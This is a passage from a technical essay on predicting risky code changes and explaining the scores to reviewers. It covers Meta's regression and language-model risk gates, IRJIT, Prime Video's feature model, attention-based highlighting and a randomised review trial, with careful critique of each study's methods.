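The reply is reasonable, but it sets a low standard. Pornprasit and colleagues found that LIME gave the same explanation for 72% to 86% of OpenStack's defect-introducing commits. If most warnings lead to the same check, a fixed checklist would suffice without any computation. An explanation is worth reading only if it directs reviewers to better checks than the checklist would, and none of these studies compared the two.

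### Showing similar past changes

*IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) instead uses earlier changes to the same project as explanations. The tool finds the lines that each bug fix altered, traces them back to the commits that introduced them, and labels those commits buggy. It treats other commits as clean once a waiting period has passed.

When a developer submits a new commit, IRJIT searches this history using BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The words here are pieces of code, such as function names. If the closest matches are mostly buggy, IRJIT flags the commit, shows the matches, and ranks the new lines by how strongly their contents are associated with past bugs.

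This explanation is more faithful than LIME's because the matches on the screen produced the label. Sahar and colleagues found IRJIT up to 112 times faster than its competitors on ten open-source projects, with comparable accuracy. IRJIT also learns from each new commit without full retraining, which is useful because just-in-time predictors tend to lose accuracy after about a year. *KG-Commit* (2026) still cites it as evidence that a lightweight method can compete with complex ones.

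A past bug can also give the reviewer something specific to look for, unlike an explanation such as "lines added > 350". If the earlier commit failed because it didn't handle an empty list, the reviewer can check the new one for the same mistake. But IRJIT matches changes by vocabulary, so they may not share a fault. Two changes may only call the same functions, or the new change may resemble a harmless part of a commit whose bug was elsewhere. The reviewer has to read the old change, and probably its fix, to tell whether the bug is relevant. Sahar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented developer who notices a missed edge case after looking at the matches, but they didn't test whether real developers do the same.

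## Meta's move from a readable regression to a language model

A company can avoid after-the-fact explanations by using a model that people can read directly, but that model may catch fewer harmful changes. Meta used a readable regression for its gates and later tested language models against it on the same changes. The results are the clearest measurement so far of how much accuracy a company loses by using a readable score.

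### From expert paths to a regression

Meta's risk scores grew out of its code freezes, periods when developers may not land changes. Meta imposed these during holidays and other busy events, when an outage would affect the most people. Engineers objected that the freezes also blocked changes to internal tools, which no user would notice. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes three attempts to block only the risky changes.

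The first relied on expert opinion. For each area of the codebase, managers chose an expert to list the file paths where changes seemed most likely to cause an incident. On past data, these lists would have gated 27.3% of changes and captured 38% of incidents, about 1.4 times as many as gating the same share of changes at random. A path list is easy to explain, but the experts had to name whole folders, and Meta could not easily adjust the lists to gate 10% of changes instead of 27%.

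The second attempt was a logistic regression that scored files on five inputs: whether an incident-causing change had ever touched the file, how often developers had changed it, whether it belonged to a core service, its test coverage, and its length. Each change took the score of its riskiest file. At the same 27.3% gating rate, this model would have captured 56% of incidents.

A third model scored the change as a whole, adding facts such as the number of files edited and the author's experience with them. It would have captured 60.8%, a small improvement over the file model. When the gate stopped fewer than 20% of changes, the file model did as well or better.

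The strongest predictor in both regressions was whether the same file had been involved in a past incident. This is close to the bug-fix count Google showed its reviewers, but it records a yes or no instead of a count and uses incidents instead of bug fixes. It shares one of that count's faults, because a file involved in one incident stays marked however well someone repairs it. But Meta's developers could not simply ignore the score, because it controlled a gate.

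The file model had its first big test in July 2023, during three days of record traffic. It gated 26% of changes. Authors landed about a third of those by selecting a pre-approved reason, and 17% of all changes had to wait. Meta had no major incidents, although three days is too short to attribute much of that to the model.

Meta switched to the change-level model for the winter freeze and gated only 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, developers landed 42% more changes and incidents fell by 52%. Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but the fall in incidents is larger than its results on past data would predict. If the previous winter's gate used the expert paths, it let through about 62% of incidents. The new model would have let through 39% while gating the same number of changes, a 37% reduction. With only 16% of changes gated, it should have caught fewer incidents. Something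 else at Meta probably improved between the two winters, or the warnings led developers to fix faults. Some incidents may also have been postponed, since a gated change can land once the freeze ends.

### Choosing predictors that developers could act on

Many of Meta's nearly 100 candidate predictors measured almost the same thing. File length and branching complexity, for example, had a correlation of 0.96. Such overlap makes a regression's individual weights hard to interpret.

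The engineers grouped the candidate measures by the source of risk they represented, such as complex code or an inexperienced author. From each group they took at least one measure that was easy to interpret and quick to calculate while a change was landing. They then considered other measures whose correlation with those already chosen was below 0.7, and dropped any that did not improve the fit. About a dozen measures remained in the version that Abreu and colleagues published.

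Mockus and colleagues found that they could make the regression easier to read without making its predictions noticeably worse, by swapping one predictor for another in the same correlated group.

They needed this freedom because some of the weights implied bad advice. In the change-level model, more reviewers and higher test coverage both raised a change's risk score. This was probably because engineers already assign extra reviewers and tests to code they consider dangerous, and the model had no direct measure of that judgement. An accurate explanation of the score would therefore have encouraged authors to remove reviewers. The engineers looked for replacement predictors that implied sensible advice and predicted incidents about as well.

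This was a reasonable fix, but the engineers chose the predictors partly for the advice people would infer from them, so the weights became even weaker evidence of what makes code dangerous.

Even with careful selection, code authors could act on only a few of the inputs. In the version Abreu and colleagues describe, an author could make the edit smaller, touch fewer files or put the code in new files. The other inputs include past incidents in the file or folder, the importance of the service, the programming language, and how many changes the author has previously landed. Authors can understand all of these, but reworking the code doesn't change them.

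### Information the regression lacks

None of these predictors describes what the edited code does. A simplified regression with invented weights shows how that affects the score:

log-odds of an incident = −7.5 + 1.8 × (past incident in file) + 0.9 × (critical service) + 0.5 × ln(1 + files changed)

Each of the two yes-or-no inputs is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model converts the log-odds into a probability using 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

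If a developer adds a comment to a file that belongs to a critical service and has a past incident, the log-odds are −7.5 + 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.35 = −4.45, a probability of about 1.2%. If another developer deletes a permission check from a file that has no past incident and doesn't belong to a critical service, the log-odds are −7.5 + 0.35 = −7.15, a probability of about 0.08%, or roughly one-fifteenth of the probability for the added comment.

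The real regression has more terms, but Abreu and colleagues confirm that it could flag a comment-only edit for this reason. The mistake was common enough to annoy Meta's engineers. In their feedback on the early models, two of their first requests were to explain high scores and to stop gating changes that edited only comments.

A simple program can detect whether an edit touches only comments, so solving the comment problem doesn't require a language model. Catching the deleted permission check is harder because a model needs the text of the change and some record of which kinds of edit have caused trouble before.

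### Turning two token probabilities into a score

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Meta's engineers used these probabilities to turn a language model into a risk model.

They gave the model the title, test plan and code of past changes, each followed by "1" if the change had caused an incident and "0" if it had not. They then fine-tuned it, which means they adjusted its internal weights so that it became better at producing the right digit. For a new change, they read off the probabilities of the two digits. If "0" had a probability of 0.90 and "1" had 0.06, for example, one could calculate the score as

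0.06 / (0.90 + 0.06) = 0.0625

Abreu and colleagues considered asking the model to write a risk score instead. They rejected this because the model might use its scale differently from one change to the next, which would make the scores useless for ranking.

The score from the digits is a good way to rank changes, but it isn't the chance of an incident. Incidents are so rare that the engineers trained the models on a mixture with five harmless changes for every harmful one. In the test data there were about 593 harmless changes for every harmful one. If a score is accurate for the training mixture, the real odds are

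real odds = score / (1 − score) × (1/593) ÷ (1/5)

A score of 0.5 would then mean a real probability of about 0.8%, so the raw number would badly mislead a reviewer. The regression used the same mixture, so its raw scores need the same correction. Meta's gates avoid the problem because they stop a chosen percentage of changes, which requires only the order of the scores.

### What the language model gained

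Abreu and colleagues trained the models on changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, 305 of which caused incidents. The best language model had 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on the company's code and past changes before fine-tuning it for risk.

| Share of changes gated | Captured by regression | Captured by best language model | Ratio | Captured per 200 incidents |
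|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1.40 | 37 and 52 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1.52 | 56 and 85 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.05 | 169 and 177 |

If Meta kept the readable regression and gated 10% of changes, it would miss about 29 more of every 200 incidents than with the language model. To catch as many as the language model does, the regression would need to gate an estimated 20% of changes, or twice as many, based on a straight line between its results at 10% and 50%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the share of incidents caught usually rises fastest over the first changes gated.

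At 50% gating, the two models perform nearly equally. The difference is about 12 incidents out of 305, which could be chance, so a company that gates half its changes gives up little by using the regression. The language model is most useful when a company can stop only a few changes.

The language model also outperformed the regression in a second Meta organisation, whose code did not overlap with the first's. With 10% of changes gated, it captured 39.4% of 160 incidents, compared with 26.3% for that organisation's own regression.

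Not every language model beat the regression. Without fine-tuning for risk, the same 13-billion-parameter model captured 19% fewer incidents than the regression at 10% gating. StarBERT, an older type of language model, did worse than the regression even after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model with 34 billion parameters beat the regression but not the smaller model trained on past changes. Mockus and colleagues had earlier tried deep learning without improving on simple regressions, so the readable model stayed competitive for some time.

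The two kinds of model had different inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much performance is lost by using a readable model. The language model had the code instead of the file and author history that the regression used. Some of the language model's gain of 29 incidents must come from having the code, which a readable model could in principle also use.

Later figures suggest the language model has improved, although they are less precise. In 2026 Adams and colleagues, describing Meta's system for landing low-risk changes without human review, gave the example of catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes. They use the example to illustrate how the score works, and give no test data or new comparison with the regression. The model has also grown, to 70 billion parameters in the version Liu and colleagues describe. Meta has come to rely more heavily on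 the score too. During a major partner event in 2024, it landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with what it calls "minimal production impact".

### What the developer sees

Most of the reasons on Meta's review page are facts about the change, such as past incidents in the same folder, rather than about its code. The language model's entry beside them only restates the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often see the tool as a black box, and that the lack of reasons for the model's score also makes it harder for Meta to find and fix the model's errors.

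The mixture may mislead people more than an empty panel would. Suppose the language model gives the deleted permission check a high score, and the panel shows a short test plan and an old incident in the folder. Both facts are true, but neither is why the language model flagged the change. The reviewer takes them as plausible reasons for the score, asks for a longer test plan, and approves the change.

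The recommended actions may not match the model either. The page's advice covers the test plan, the size of the change and the number of reviewers, but only size is an input to the regression published in 2024. In that version, the language model receives the test plan but not the number of reviewers. Meta may have changed the inputs since, and adding a second reviewer is sensible anyway. But an author can't tell from the page which actions would lower the score and which are general good practice.

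Abreu and colleagues kept part of the old model by feeding the language model's score into the regression as another predictor. They used the average score whenever the language model took too long to respond. The regression can then use both the code and its history. It remains readable except for one input, although that input may matter most. Meta could at least show how much of each score came from the language model, so that reviewers would know how much remained unexplained. Its researchers have instead tried highlighting the code that the language model attended to most.

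### Computing time and design time

A regression trains in minutes on ordinary processors, but designing one is slow because somebody has to build its predictors first. Meta's team regularly repeated the selection of predictors to keep the model up to date.

Fine-tuning the language models took two to four hours on a cluster of 64 high-end graphics processors (GPUs), or 128 to 256 GPU-hours. The continuing cost of running the model is probably small for a company of Meta's size. If each score occupied one GPU for ten seconds and developers submitted 50,000 changes a day, the company would need about six GPUs running continuously.

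Both models also depend on people to identify which change caused each incident. Meta's experts do this when they review each incident. Most research on defect prediction relies instead on automatic guesses, which are often wrong. A company without records like Meta's might therefore not get the same results from either model.

Engineers spent weeks choosing measures that developers would understand, and the review page could then use those measures to explain a risk score. A language model makes this work unnecessary, but the company then needs another way to explain the scores.

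Smaller projects can now copy the approach. In *DRS-OSS*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) present an open-source version built on an 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained on a single GPU in about two weeks. They gave it the code, the commit message and the kind of facts a regression uses, such as the author's experience. Language models handle raw numbers poorly, so the researchers converted each value into a category from "very low" to "very high".

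On ApacheJIT, a public collection of commits from Apache projects, the model caught 50.3% of defective commits by flagging 10% of all commits. This figure can't be compared with Meta's 42.3%, because ordinary defects are far more common than production incidents. The tool labels each commit "risky" or "safe" and posts a confidence score. It can also generate explanations for very small changes, but Sayedsalehi and colleagues left this feature off by default and did not evaluate it. By default, open-source reviewers therefore get even less explanation than Meta's reviewers.

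### Prime Video's named features

A model can use the code and still be partly explainable. The Prime Video study, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, uses a language model to measure the code and a separate, smaller model to predict the risk. The smaller model's inputs therefore have names, such as "maximum nesting depth", which is how many conditions and loops sit inside one another.

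The team began with 377 reports of incidents attributed to a change. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, to find the responsible commits, and experts checked the links for 2024. The team then kept only the commits in the packages with the most incidents, which left 149 risky commits, and combined them with 2,831 safe ones.

They described each commit with 28 features in three groups. Code-level features cover structure and complexity, change-level features cover the size of the edit, and the third group contains the purpose of the change and the number of style violations. Claude extracted the first two groups and classified the purpose, while conventional checking tools counted the violations. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then estimated the risk.

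Averaged over Prime Video's data and a sample from ApacheJIT, XGBoost had a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81. Recall is the capture rate, precision is the share of flags that are right, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The team then removed groups of features to find out which ones mattered, a method called ablation. These are the results on Prime Video's data:

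| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| All except code structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| All except size of edit | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| All except purpose and style | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Code structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Size of edit only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Purpose and style only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |

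The team concludes that complexity predicts risk much better than size does. If so, "reduce lines added" is poor advice as well as easy to game. But the result may partly come from averaging each commit's measurements across the files it edited. An edit of 50 lines in each of ten files would count as 50 lines rather than 500, which removes much of the information that makes size useful. In Meta's change-level regression, the amount of code involved was one of the stronger predictors.

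The headline accuracy is also probably too high. The team used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the commits into ten parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other nine. They did not split the commits by date, so a model could learn from commits made after the ones it was predicting. The 149 risky commits came from only 100 code reviews, so two commits from the same review could fall into different parts. A model could then be tested on a commit almost identical to one in its training data.

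The ApacheJIT results give some support to this suspicion. XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.771 on a sample in which only one commit in twenty was defective. Sayedsalehi and colleagues, who tested a much larger model only on commits later than its training data, reported 0.641. Their test set contained a higher share of defective commits, which should have made a high F1 easier to reach. The two samples differ in other ways, but such a large gap in favour of the simpler model is a reason to wait for a test in date order.

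Prime Video's team also asked Claude to classify commits directly. The best version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six labelled examples, reached an F1 of only 0.261 on Prime Video's commits, and 84% of its warnings were wrong. It did better than the older Sonnet 3.7, so later models may have narrowed the gap. Like Meta's results, this suggests a general language model needs training on past incidents before its risk judgements are worth showing.

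### Can reviewers trust the extracted features?

The team checked Claude's measurements against those of conventional scripts on 60 samples. The correlation averaged 0.730, so a linear fit to the scripts' values explains only about 53% of the variation in Claude's. A second measure, of how consistent repeated measurements are, averaged 0.861. Because these are averages, Claude may have counted some features almost perfectly and others badly. Experts also checked 50 classifications of a change's purpose, but the paper doesn't give the result.

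The team argues that these errors do little harm because the predictor learns from measurements with the same errors it will meet in use. This is a reasonable defence of the predictions, as long as nobody replaces the language model without retraining the predictor, but it is weak when the measurements are used to explain a score. If Claude consistently reports a nesting depth of seven when the true depth is four, XGBoost can adjust for the error, but a reviewer who is shown that measurement gets false information about the code.

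Reviewers can check a named feature, such as the number of nested loops, by counting it themselves or running a tool that does. A company could also recalculate the few features it displays before showing them. Neither check is possible for an explanation like "predicts high risk based on diff content", because it doesn't name a specific feature.

Named inputs don't make the whole model readable, though. XGBoost combines the features through too many trees for a person to follow, so explaining a score would require a method such as SHAP, and Shin and colleagues found similar methods unstable. The team also tried a more readable model, logistic regression, but its F1 was 0.145. That is a much larger loss than Meta had with its regression, though part of the gap may come from the random splits, since a flexible model like XGBoost can memorise similar commits more easily. The paper describes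 the predictions as explainable, but the team has not yet shown explanations to developers or tested whether they help anyone find a fault.

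## Highlighting the code a risk model attended to

The language model's entry on Meta's review page gives no reason for a high score. In July 2026 Liu and colleagues published an attempt to fix this by highlighting the parts of a change that the model drew on most. They identified these parts from the model's existing attention weights, so highlighting them required no further training.

### How attention works

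A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers. It combines these lists to produce its next token, and attention sets how much each one contributes. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) describes the steps that the many versions of attention share. The model calculates a weight for each piece of input, multiplies each list by its weight, and adds up the results. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined list comes mostly from the first token's list.

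A large model repeats this in many layers, each working on the output of the one before. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own weights. By the last layer, the list for each token also contains information from earlier tokens.

### From tokens to highlighted hunks

Meta's model responds with a single token, "1" or "0", so the method only needs the weights that link this token to the input. It then takes five steps:

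1. Average the last layer's weights over all its heads, which gives each input token one number.
2. Rejoin tokens that belong to the same word, if the model's tokens mark where words begin.
3. Average the results within each line to get a line score.
4. Add up the 20 highest line scores in each hunk to get a hunk score.
5. Highlight the hunks with the highest scores.

Suppose a model has two heads, and a change deletes a line of four tokens that checks a user's permission. One head gives the tokens weights of 0.010, 0.014, 0.002 and 0.002, and the other gives them 0.002, 0.018, 0.006 and 0.002. The averages are 0.006, 0.016, 0.004 and 0.002, so the line scores 0.007. The whole change has three hunks:

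| Hunk | Lines | Line scores | Hunk score | Average line score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deletes a permission check | 3 | 0.007, 0.005, 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| B: adds routine logging | 25 | 0.001 each | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| C: renames a variable | 4 | 0.002 each | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Adding up line scores favours longer hunks, up to 20 lines, so the logging comes first even though its lines average only a fifth of the attention that the permission check's lines get. Liu and colleagues chose their scoring rules by trying them on a separate set of changes, and they argue the 20-line limit stops very large hunks from dominating. But their top-ranked hunks averaged only about 20 lines, so the limit probably had no effect on many of them.

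The tool also gives test files a score of zero, because they rarely cause incidents. It recognises them by 16 patterns in their file paths.

Highlighting should take little extra computation, although Liu and colleagues give no timings. Some fast implementations of attention don't store the attention weights, so a company that uses one has to recalculate them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) found that recalculating them took less than half as long as one run of an 8-billion-parameter model. That measurement covered every layer, and Meta needs only the last.

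### The test on past incidents

To test the highlights, Liu and colleagues collected changes that had caused outages. An expert, usually the change's author, marked the lines responsible in each change, and three other engineers checked the markings. The researchers kept only changes where the expert was highly confident, which may have favoured faults that are easy to locate. A change counted as covered if the highlighted code included at least one marked line.

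| Code highlighted | Changes covered | Average lines shown | Share of changed lines shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lines | 30.76% | 10 | 7.60% |
| Top 20 lines | 42.30% | 20 | 15.20% |
| Top 30 lines | 53.85% | 30 | 22.8% |
| Top hunk | 30.76% | 20.22 | 15.37% |
| Top 2 hunks | 53.85% | 34.57 | 26.28% |
| Top 3 hunks | 64.38% | 50.19 | 38.15% |
| Top file | 50.00% | 55.11 | 41.90% |
| Top 2 files | 69.23% | 79.68 | 60.50% |
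| Top 3 files | 92.30% | 103.40 | 78.61% |

Liu and colleagues recommend showing the top two hunks. The top 30 lines cover as many changes with slightly less code, but scattered lines are hard to understand without the code around them. Highlighting whole files helps little because the top three files make up most of the change.

The paper doesn't give the number of changes tested. Almost all the coverage figures are consistent with 26 changes (for example, 8, 11 and 14 out of 26), although a multiple such as 52 would also fit. The exception, 64.38%, may be a typo for 65.38%, which is 17 out of 26. If there were 26 changes, the main result is 14 successes out of 26, and the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage is about 35% to 71%.

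Liu and colleagues define the share of code shown as the average of each change's own share, but they seem to have divided by the average size of a change, since every reported share equals the number of lines shown divided by about 131.6. This gives large changes more influence, so the top two hunks probably make up more than 26% of the code in a typical smaller change. If a change has only one or two hunks, the tool highlights all of it, so it necessarily covers the fault. The paper doesn't mention excluding such changes.

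The only comparison in the paper is with Meta's existing page, which highlights nothing. If each fault were a single line in a random place, highlighting 26% of the lines at random would cover the fault in about 7 of the 26 changes. Highlighting by attention covered it in 14, which is probably too many to be luck. But experts could mark several lines, and highlighting any one of them counted, so random highlighting might do better than this estimate.

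A more useful comparison would be with simple rules, such as highlighting the two largest hunks or the first two. Large hunks contain more lines that could be wrong, and the scoring method already favours them. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the 54% comes from attention and how much from length.

Every change in the test had caused an outage, whereas most flagged changes that reviewers see are harmless. In the earlier example, the model flagged 10,000 changes, of which 80 caused incidents. At 53.85% coverage, the top two hunks would include the cause of about 43 of those incidents. The tool would also highlight two hunks in each of the 9,920 harmless changes. If these changes were similar in size to the ones in the test, reviewers would see about 346,000 highlighted lines, or 8,000 for each cause highlighted. They would have to read about 1.3 million lines to review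 all the flagged changes in full.

### What engineers said about the highlights

Liu and colleagues added the highlights to Meta's review tool and invited comments. They received 55 responses, 7 positive and 48 negative. Seventeen of the negative responses included text, which raised three complaints:

- The tool highlighted test files and automatically generated code, because its path patterns missed some of them.
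- It highlighted boilerplate instead of the specific edit likely to cause trouble.
- It didn't indicate whether the highlighted code had raised or lowered the risk score.

The researchers treat this feedback as help with debugging rather than as a usability study, because the sample was small, uncontrolled and self-selected. That is fair, since annoyed people are more likely to respond. Incidents are also rare, so even a method that worked well would draw many complaints. Still, the complaints are about real faults in the tool, and the third applies to attention in general.

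An attention weight doesn't show whether a piece of code raised or lowered the risk score. Suppose a change adds a risky database query and a switch that keeps the new code turned off for most users. The switch gets a weight of 0.30 and lowers the score by 2 per unit of weight. The query gets a weight of 0.10 and raises the score by 9 per unit. The total effect is −0.6 + 0.9 = +0.3, so the score rises because of the query, but the tool highlights the switch because its weight is larger. The reviewer may then spend time looking for a fault in the switch, which makes the change safer.

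In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues, a separate research group, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the highest attention and checked whether the model became more confident in its prediction, which would mean the input had been pushing against it. This happened in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how the prediction would respond to a small change in that weight, reduced these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. The models were older and much smaller than Meta's, so the rate for Meta's model could be quite different. Gradients would also require more computation, because the model has to run backwards to calculate them. Meta's researchers say they are looking for a way to identify the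 direction in which an input pushes the prediction.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention can explain a prediction began with text classifiers, many of them recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

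"Attention is not Explanation" found that attention weights usually didn't agree closely with other measures of a word's importance. On movie reviews, they had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Replacing the weights with very different ones also often gave almost the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights suggested that "waste" was responsible for the score and the new ones suggested "was", but the score stayed at 0.01. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determined the answer.

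Jain and Wallace suspected that the network had mixed information from the whole text into each position before applying attention. In simpler models without this mixing, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Meta's method may have a similar problem because it uses attention from the last layer, where a high weight on one line may reflect information from an earlier line.

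Serrano and Smith reached a milder conclusion, that attention is a noisy guide to importance, after setting attention weights to zero in trained classifiers. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases it did not change the model's decision. Changing the decision often took fewer removals when items were ranked by gradients instead of attention weights.

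In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, although a model learns its attention together with its other parts. In their view, a fair comparison would use a whole model that had learned to make the same predictions with different attention. They also argued that attention provides one explanation, not the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

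Wiegreffe and Pinter then succeeded in training such rivals, but the rivals' attention differed less from the original than the hand-made weights did. They also used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that looked at words one at a time. On the diabetes records, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.753, the rival's gave 0.503 and equal weights gave 0.404. The original weights also did clearly better than the rival's on two sets of movie reviews, but the two performed equally well on anaemia records. So attention does seem to contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless conceded that the existence of rivals should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction.

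*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants a faithful explanation would choose attention when other methods, such as those based on gradients, are designed to provide one. One reason is that some alternatives need much more computation. Deleting each part of a change in turn, for example, means running the model again for every deletion, which would take a lot of computing power at Meta's volume of changes.

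Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a possible compromise. They found that averaging attention over heads worked well for some modern language models and badly for others. One reason may be that some heads are more useful than others. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes heads that put high weights on neighbouring tokens but hardly affect the output. Rather than weighting all heads equally, Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned how much to rely on each one by deleting parts of 2,000 example inputs and measuring the effects. Their method matched approaches that need many deletions for every new input.

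The learning took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. Meta does a comparable number of runs to score a few days' changes, so it probably has enough compute for the learning. Meta's method gives every head equal weight. Liu and colleagues do not report deleting the highlighted code to see whether the score falls.

Experiments that alter attention directly are another reason for caution. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that four language models gave to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16–24%. The average effect on behaviour was close to zero in three of the models, and the fourth showed early signs of harm. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to more meaningful words or to code.

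### Evidence from code

Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test of Meta's approach in *Where's the Bug?*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, from the same family as Meta's, to classify code as buggy or not, then used its last-layer attention to locate the bug. The top-ranked line was correct 6.7% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing, because it was almost always the first line. Language models tend to attend heavily to their first few tokens, whatever these contain. If Meta's prompt begins with instructions, this attention may fall on them instead of on the code.

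Stein and colleagues did much better by adding a small attention layer to a Llama model and training only that layer to detect bugs. The line it ranked first contained the bug 35% of the time. Attention can therefore help locate faults, but a model's existing attention weights may not be the right ones to use. On one set of real Java bugs, every method they tested did little better than chance once the code reached 60 lines, and the average change in Meta's test has about 132 lines.

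Some evidence supports using existing attention weights. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) reports that lines a language model identified as vulnerable consistently stood out in its attention. However, the model had already found these lines, and the paper also reports that models often miss vulnerable lines in long pieces of code.

A highlight may miss the fault even when it correctly shows which lines the model relied on. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) used attention and two more advanced methods to identify the lines that most influenced several detectors, then compared them with the lines that were actually vulnerable. Harmless lines consistently biased the predictions. In one example, a detector correctly flagged a function whose fault was on line 4, but it relied on lines 3 and 5.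 Highlighting lines 3 and 5 would accurately show what the detector used, which would help an engineer improve it but could mislead a reviewer looking for the bug.

### Usefulness without faithfulness

Liu and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by presenting attention only as "a practical proxy signal" and not as a faithful account of the score. A highlight can't contain invented facts, as the written reasons they ruled out could, but a reviewer who sees a highlight without a reason may assume a wrong one.

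This is a reasonable position for a review tool, but then the case for the highlights depends entirely on their usefulness. The coverage test shows only that the cause is often among the highlighted lines. Liu and colleagues haven't yet measured whether reviewers notice it there, find faults faster or prevent more incidents. Outside code review, Akula and Zhu (2022) found in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* that attention-based explanations did not increase people's trust in a model or their reliance on it, even on tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance.

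Relying more on the highlights could also do harm. In 12 of what appear to be 26 test changes, the top two hunks did not include the cause. A reviewer who read those hunks carefully and skimmed the rest could miss a fault they would have found without the highlights.

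## A randomised trial of risk warnings in code review

Meta ran a five-week randomised trial to test how a broader intervention than highlighting affects reviewers' behaviour. Paraspatki and colleagues gave some high-risk changes an extra reviewer and a prompt before landing. They know of no earlier industry study that rigorously tested whether such measures improve review. Unlike Google's before-and-after comparison, the trial had a control group.

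### The design

The trial covered the riskiest 5% of changes by Diff Risk Score, excluding configuration changes. Meta split 15,794 of them at random by ID number. It used the standard review process for 7,981 changes and a new one, called Risky Diff Reviewer, for the other 7,813.

In the new process, recommendation software added a reviewer who had recently worked with the author or the files. The author could clear the warning by getting approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, or by adding a way to undo the change safely, such as a switch that turns the new code off. An author who did neither could land the change by entering a reason, such as an urgent fix, in a dialog box. The paper reports that few authors bypassed the process but gives no figure.

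It is unclear whether people working on control changes also saw the warning. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the new process as building on the review page's warning and highlights, which suggests that both groups saw them. But they also credit the results partly to "flagging the riskiness of a diff", which makes sense only if control changes had no flag. It is even less clear whether either group saw the highlights. Meta described them as part of the score in August 2025, but Liu and colleagues, who published in the same month as the trial, call "no highlighting" the current production baseline.

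If both groups saw the same warning, the trial measured only the extra reviewer and the dialog. Otherwise it measured the whole package.

### What changed

| Measure | Difference from control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% | 0.01 |
| Final version below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% | below 0.005 |
| Comments | +6.18% | below 0.005 |
| Comments of 200 characters or more | +9% | below 0.005 |
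| People commenting | +5.63% | below 0.005 |
| Versions of the change | +4.89% | below 0.005 |
| Reviewers' years at the company | +2.21% | below 0.005 |
| Reviewers' viewing time | +0.97% | below 0.005 |
| Processing time, from submission to landing | +0.45% | 0.02 |
| Rejections | not significant | 0.44 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the new process had no effect. The paper gives no base rates, but these all appear to be relative differences. The paper describes the 9.56% as relative in its discussion, and percentage changes in counts and times are relative by definition. The abandonment figure must also be relative, because a rise of 13 percentage points between groups this large would have a p-value far below 0.01. Under a simple comparison of proportions, the reported p-value implies that authors probably abandoned about 9% of control changes and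 10% of treated ones, or roughly 90 extra changes.

Paraspatki and colleagues interpret the extra abandonment as a sign of caution, which may be partly right. But an author can also abandon a change and resubmit the same code, perhaps in smaller pieces, and each new submission would get a new ID and a new random assignment. The paper doesn't report how many abandoned changes were resubmitted.

The increase in comments mostly reflects more people commenting. Comments rose 6.18% and commenters 5.63%, so the number of comments per commenter hardly changed. The number of long comments rose somewhat more, which is modest evidence of more substantial discussion.

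The two time figures are hard to take literally. With groups of this size, a plain comparison of averages could detect a 0.45% difference only if processing times typically varied by no more than about 12% around their mean. Actual times vary far more, since some changes land within the hour and others take days. Meta's analysts may have compared the logarithms of the times, in which case the real delay could be several times larger than 0.45%. The 0.97% rise in viewing time has the same problem, so the trial is weak evidence that the extra scrutiny added almost no time.

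### What a better-chosen reviewer added

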